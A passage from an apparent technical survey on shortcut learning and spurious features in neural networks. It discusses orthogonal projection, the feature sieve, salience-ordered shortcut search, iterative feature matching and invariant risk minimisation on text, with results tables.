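Morwani and colleagues tested replacement directly with OrthoP (orthogonal projection). They trained a head on ResNet-50 features, as in their rank measurements, then removed the few directions that it mainly used and trained a second head on the rest. The comparison below also includes pairs of heads trained independently on the full input. "Shared mistakes" is the percentage of the more accurate head's mistakes that the other head also made.

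| Dataset | First head's accuracy | Second head's accuracy | Shared mistakes, independent heads | Shared mistakes, first and second heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 93.35% | 91.35% | 96.1% | 78.9% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 79.67% | 71.93% | 93.4% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 90.29% | 89.92% | 97.1% | 85.5% |
| Digits and vehicles | 99.69% | 98.95% | 100% | 94.4% |

The second head was nearly as accurate as the first on three of the four datasets, so other directions could replace the removed ones. Averaging the two heads' outputs was also more robust to random noise than averaging the outputs of two independently trained heads.

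But the two heads were not very different. On binary Imagenette, the second head made 79% of the mistakes the first head made, compared with about 9% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Among images of the same class, the correlation between their outputs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 across the four datasets. Morwani and colleagues prove that in their independent features model, the two heads use entirely separate features. The outputs should then be uncorrelated within a class, so the model does not describe these photographs well.

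There are at least two possible explanations: some pictures may be hard to classify by any feature, or several directions may carry the same feature, so that removing one leaves usable copies in the others. If the second head used another copy of the same shortcut, an environment that broke this shortcut would affect both heads, so no extra environment would be needed. If it used a new shortcut, there would be more features to vary. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because Morwani and colleagues removed directions rather than known properties of the pictures.

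They also report only one round of removal. Yunis's repeated removals on digits and vehicles are better evidence that networks can use many features, one after another, as earlier ones are removed.

### The feature sieve

A network can also be forced to give up simple features while it is still training. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, attach a small auxiliary network to one of the main network's intermediate layers and alternate between two steps:

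1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from that layer, without changing the main network.
2. The auxiliary network is frozen, and the main network's earlier layers change so that the auxiliary network's output becomes equally likely for every class.

The second step erases the information that the auxiliary network used. The main network is still trained on the task, so it has to learn features that the auxiliary network cannot use. Attaching the auxiliary network closer to the input, or giving it fewer layers, limits the sieve to simpler features.

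Tiwari and Shenoy tested the sieve on two datasets, one of coloured digits and one of digits paired with vehicles. Each dataset had two perfectly predictive features. The simple one was the colour in the first dataset and the digit in the second. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Training data | Method | Accuracy, simple feature randomised | Accuracy, complex feature randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Ordinary training | 57.0% | 92.2% |
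| Coloured digits | Sieve | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Digits and vehicles | Ordinary training | 58.1% | 100% |
| Digits and vehicles | Sieve | 62.4% | 48.9% |

On coloured digits, the network almost completely replaced colour with shape. On digits and vehicles, it stopped using the digit but learned little about the vehicles that helped with the task. Its accuracy with randomised digits was only about four percentage points higher than after ordinary training, although a different network had reached 95.4% on the vehicle photographs alone. Removing a shortcut therefore does not guarantee that a network will learn to use the core feature well.

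The sieve does not identify which feature is spurious, and the simple one may be the core feature. In these tests, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using validation data in which the unwanted feature was random. When they wanted the network to use the simple feature, they randomised the complex one in the validation data, and the network used the simple one. The validation data served as an extra environment. If a new shortcut replaced the first, the validation data would have to break the new shortcut's correlation with the label too.

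The sieve can also help without data from another environment. In one dataset, the task is to recognise an activity, such as climbing, that always appears against a typical background in training and an unusual one in testing. With settings chosen on held-out training images, the sieve reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for ordinary training. When Tiwari and Shenoy instead chose the settings on images with unusual backgrounds, accuracy rose to 72.1% with the sieve and 51.9% with ordinary training. Both networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may already have had useful features for recognising people and objects.

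### Finding shortcuts in order of salience

Alavi analyses a search that removes one shortcut at a time. The experimenter starts with a list of possible edits to the input, such as a new background, and measures how much each edit changes the network's output on average. The experimenter then adds the edit with the largest effect to the training data, retrains the network, and repeats the search.

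In Alavi's linear model, randomising a spurious feature reverses its value half the time, and each reversal changes the output by twice the feature's salience, so the average change equals the salience. The search therefore finds shortcuts in decreasing order of salience. It stops when no remaining edit changes the output more than harmless edits do, such as flipping the picture.

In this model, removing the strongest shortcut leaves the weights on the others unchanged, so the model was already using the second-strongest. In the slab data, by contrast, networks replaced the removed feature with features they had previously ignored. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by measuring how much the second feature changes the output before and after removing the first. Accuracy alone may not distinguish them, since a strong shortcut can hide the effect of a weaker one.

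Alavi tested the search on the cat and dog images with four added shortcuts, and it found all four in every run, in nearly the expected order. Accuracy on the worst group reached 71.3%, about the same as when training randomised all four from the start. On Waterbirds with an added watermark, the search found both the background and the watermark in the first round and nothing new in the second.

These tests gave the search a list that already contained the shortcuts. A variant that proposes candidates from the network's mistakes usually found both shortcuts on Waterbirds, but in one run it found the watermark only after training had randomised the background. A shortcut found late can therefore look like a replacement for an earlier one, even if the network was already using it.

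Alavi added eight shortcuts and randomised only four, which did not stop the network from relying on the other four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups in which only some of those four conflicted with the label.

An experimenter must also be able to change the feature the search identifies. When Alavi used an image generator instead of exact edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. On UrbanCars, accuracy on the worst group was 72.0% with generated edits and 94.1% with exact ones.

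### With 1,000 spurious features and three in use

Suppose the data contain 1,000 spurious features and an ordinarily trained network uses three of them. The number of features that environments must vary depends on what the network does when those three stop working. In the middle case below, the core feature has a salience of 2.20, the strongest spurious feature has a salience of 3, and each subsequent spurious feature is 10% less salient than the one before. The last column uses the linear theorem's count, which is one more environment than the number of features.

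| What happens after removal | Features to vary | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 3 | 4 |
| Replacement until the core outweighs the rest | 25 | 26 |
| Full replacement | 1,000 | 1,001 |

In the first case, the network switches directly to the core feature, while in the second it keeps adopting the strongest remaining spurious features. The saliences of all 1,000 spurious features add up to about 30. Removing the 24 strongest leaves a total of 2.39, still more than the core feature's 2.20. Removing 25 leaves 2.15, so the core feature determines the decision even if all the remaining spurious features conflict with it. If the network could never use more than three spurious features at once, removing 13 would be enough.

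Full replacement could occur if every spurious feature predicted the training labels perfectly and was simpler than the core feature. Each time training removed one set of shortcuts, another set would still be easier to learn than the core feature, until no shortcuts were left.

The middle result depends heavily on how quickly salience declines. If each feature were only 1% weaker than the one before, training would have to remove 489 features instead of 25, but m would still be 3 in the original network. We therefore cannot determine how many features the environments need to vary by measuring m on that network.

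An experimenter who can edit the data does not need the number of environments to match the number of features. A single altered training set could randomise all 25 features independently, as CoinRun's random coin positions broke several position-based proxies at once. The difficulty would then be finding and editing the features rather than collecting 26 environments.

Naturally occurring environments may vary many features besides the first three, so an experimenter could also try to reuse the same four environments in each round. But the features remaining after each round would include mixtures that happen to look stable in those four, and repeating the test on the same environments could not rule these mixtures out.

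### Iterative feature matching

Using fresh environments in each round solves this problem under certain assumptions. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that an algorithm of this kind needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of d_s. Their model resembles the earlier linear one, but the covariance of the spurious features, which describes how they vary together, is partly random in each environment:

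Σ_e = Σ̄_e + G_eG_eᵀ.

Here Σ̄_e can be any covariance matrix of bounded size, and the entries of G_e are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The mean and covariance of the core features, given the label, are the same everywhere. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a small group of environments that earlier rounds have not used.
2. Within each class, find the largest set of directions along which the features' second moments (the averages of their squares and products) agree across the group. Discard everything else.
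3. Repeat with new environments until only r directions remain, where r is the number of core dimensions, which the experimenter must know.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the remaining directions.

A rough count of equations shows why working in rounds helps. Suppose the algorithm must rule out every set of 500 directions among 1,000 spurious dimensions. Choosing such a set involves 500 × 500 = 250,000 free parameters. Requiring the covariances of two environments to agree gives 500 × 501/2 = 125,250 equations. Three environments give two such comparisons, or 250,500 equations. This is slightly more than the number of parameters, so in general no set of 500 purely spurious directions will match across all three.

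A single direction is much harder to rule out. Choosing one involves 999 free parameters, and each comparison gives only one equation, so it would take about 1,000 comparisons. The algorithm avoids this by halving the number of spurious dimensions in each round and then searching only among those that remain. Going from 1,000 dimensions to none takes about ten rounds, so if three environments were enough for each round, the total would be around 30. The theorem does not guarantee this exact number, because it omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

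Fewer environments are enough because the covariances are random. If the spurious features had the same covariance in every environment and only their means changed, each new environment would rule out roughly one more direction, and the number of environments needed would again grow linearly. Chen and colleagues also describe an algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments under their assumption, though they consider it too brittle for other settings.

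Simplicity bias has no role in the proof. The algorithm discards directions before it trains a classifier, so it does not matter which features a network would use or how many. The features are also equally simple, in the sense that all are linear.

Chen and colleagues show that the usual methods can still fail with the random covariances. With d_s environments or fewer, there are cases in which any linear classifier that reaches a certain training accuracy is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means are reversed. That training accuracy can be only slightly above 50% if the core features are weak. A purely spurious direction can also satisfy the invariant risk minimisation constraint if the spurious means are linearly independent.

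In an experiment with three core and 32 spurious dimensions, the researchers varied the number of environments from 3 to 15. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. The data closely followed the theorem's assumptions, so the result mainly shows that the method works with a finite amount of data.

They also tested neural networks on images of digits with an added row of noise whose covariance depended on the environment. The first stage of their algorithm would not have extracted useful information about the digits, so they modified an existing method that matches features while training the classifier. Matching features at several layers worked better than matching only the last one. The result supports the general approach, but the logarithmic guarantee does not apply to these networks.

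### Two environments for shortcuts in text

Invariant risk minimisation can work with very few environments when only one shortcut varies. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, which topic a news article covered, and whether a film description belonged to a thriller or a romance. They used a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers.

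The researchers created the shortcuts in three ways:

- They inserted a word associated with the label before common words such as "the". It agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- They let a hidden factor influence both the label and an inserted feature. The feature misrepresented the hidden factor 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
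- They selected texts so that an existing feature agreed with the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

They reversed each shortcut in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation was more accurate there than ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data resembling the training set, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate, because it discarded some information that was useful for that data.

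Success with two environments and 768 input dimensions is consistent with the linear theorem if each shortcut counts as a single dimension. The theorem counts the spurious dimensions that vary between environments, and the researchers deliberately varied only one shortcut in each experiment, though the shortcuts differed across experiments. With one varying dimension, the theorem also requires two environments.

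The results are also weak evidence about simplicity bias, because the language model was frozen and the linear classifier could not learn new features. Later experiments used associations between gender and profession, and between actors' names and the label. Grunenwald and colleagues found that features with real meaning, such as actors' names, require a more careful choice of penalty, because discarding them can also discard useful information.

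Success with a deliberately varied shortcut may not carry over to naturally occurring environments. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, invariant risk minimisation helped little when the environments were different genres of text, but it helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

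The nine comparisons also do not test whether the classifier replaced the inserted word with another spurious feature. The training and test texts came from the same collections, so other spurious features could predict the label equally well in both, and test accuracy would not show whether the classifier had switched to one of them.
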